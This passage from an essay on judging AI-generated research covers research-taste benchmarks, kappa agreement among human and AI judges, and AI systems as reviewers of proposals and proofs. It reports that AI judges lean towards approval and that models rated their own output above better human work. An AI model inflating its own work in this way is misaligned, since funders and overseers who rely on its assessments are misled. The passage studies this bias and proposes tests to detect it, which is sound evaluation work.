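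Other tests of how well AI chooses research questions use different standards but have roughly similar results. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This standard rewards predicting what a field will do, so an excellent idea that nobody in the field had would get no credit.

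An organisation can also have its own staff judge AI work on tasks they know well. Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, did this with six recent models and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

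Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the hand grading and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The domain experts apparently saw a difference that automatic scores had missed. However, the grades reflect one organisation's taste, applied to a small set of its own tasks, and other experts might have graded the same work differently.

### How far judges of AI research agree

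Experts' opinions are a poor substitute for ground truth if the experts don't agree. In one small study from 2026, pairs of qualified raters agreed about AI-made research only 58% of the time. If they were choosing between two equally likely verdicts, they would agree 50% of the time by chance.

A measure called kappa makes such figures easier to compare, because it removes the agreement that chance would produce:

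kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two equally likely choices, the 77% agreement in TASTE corresponds to a kappa of 0.54, and the best model's 60% corresponds to 0.20.

AI judges have no better record of agreeing with one another. In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) had six models read recent papers on language technology and propose a total of 415 small follow-up experiments. Two AI judges searched the literature to decide how new each experiment was, and their kappa was 0.27. If each judge called 60% of the experiments new, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.27 would mean they agreed only about 65% of the time. Experienced people also disagree about novelty, and one judge may have found an older paper that the other missed.

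Funders rarely learn what a rejected proposal would have produced, but Kanke's experiments needed few enough resources that other AI agents could attempt all of them, including those the proposing agent had ranked last. Three AI auditors then examined the results. They and the novelty judges counted 194 experiments, or 47%, as sound, valuable and new. The proposing agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no sign that it did better than the experiment the agent had happened to write down first.

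The agents therefore produced many worthwhile experiments without showing that they could judge which ones were worth running. But every verdict came from another AI system, and the count of 194 depends on the two novelty judges, which agreed little with each other. The results would have been much easier to interpret if a few human experts had graded a random sample of the experiments.

Ratings of ideas can also change after someone tries the ideas. Kanke cites work by Si and colleagues in which expert researchers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, without knowing which were which. The AI's advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. An evaluator who sees only a proposal may be responding to how original it sounds.

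Some research produced by AI might have no reviewers who know its subject closely. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for combinations of ideas that fit together but that no existing group of researchers seems well placed to propose. Human experts rated its ideas about as highly as those of the strongest ordinary AI method. But if the system works as intended, its best ideas are at least partly outside everyone's expertise. A panel could include an expert on each part, but none of them would have experience with the combination.

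### AI systems as reviewers

An AI system is trained on far more text than any panel member has read, so it might supply the expertise that a panel lacks. There is some evidence that it can help find errors. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without Lean. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems within hours. Experts would normally need weeks or months to work through 940 pages. It's unclear from this case how many of the objections were wrong, but a specialist can check a specific objection much faster than a whole manuscript.

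AI systems look much weaker as judges of merit. Besides the results on TASTE, Kanke cites research by Ho and colleagues in which language models judging the soundness of proposals leaned strongly towards approval. In Epoch's test, the models also rated their own output above better work by people. This bias does more damage than general leniency because it can put a machine's proposal above a better one from a person. Removing the author's name may not help, since a model might still favour writing in its own style. A funder could avoid part of the problem by having AI reviewers compare AI-made proposals only with one another, but not if the proposals come from different models and each model favours its own.

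Using an AI reviewer from another company may be only a partial remedy. In Kanke's study, the four larger models, which came from two companies, worked on one of the papers both alone and in teams. In all eight cases, they began by proposing the same check of the same argument. That may have been the right place to start. But if models from different companies tend to look in the same places, they will also tend to miss the same problems, and three favourable AI reviews could provide little more evidence than one.

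Planting errors in papers would be a good way to test AI reviewers. An editor could put known flaws into some human papers and some AI-made ones, leave others sound, and send them all to AI reviewers and domain experts without saying which were AI-made. The editor could then measure how many of the flaws the AI reviewers caught and how often they reported errors that weren't there. Comparing the scores for human and AI-made papers with the same flaws would show whether the reviewers favoured either kind. The test would not show whether AI reviewers can recognise an important new idea, because nobody knows how to insert one into a paper deliberately.
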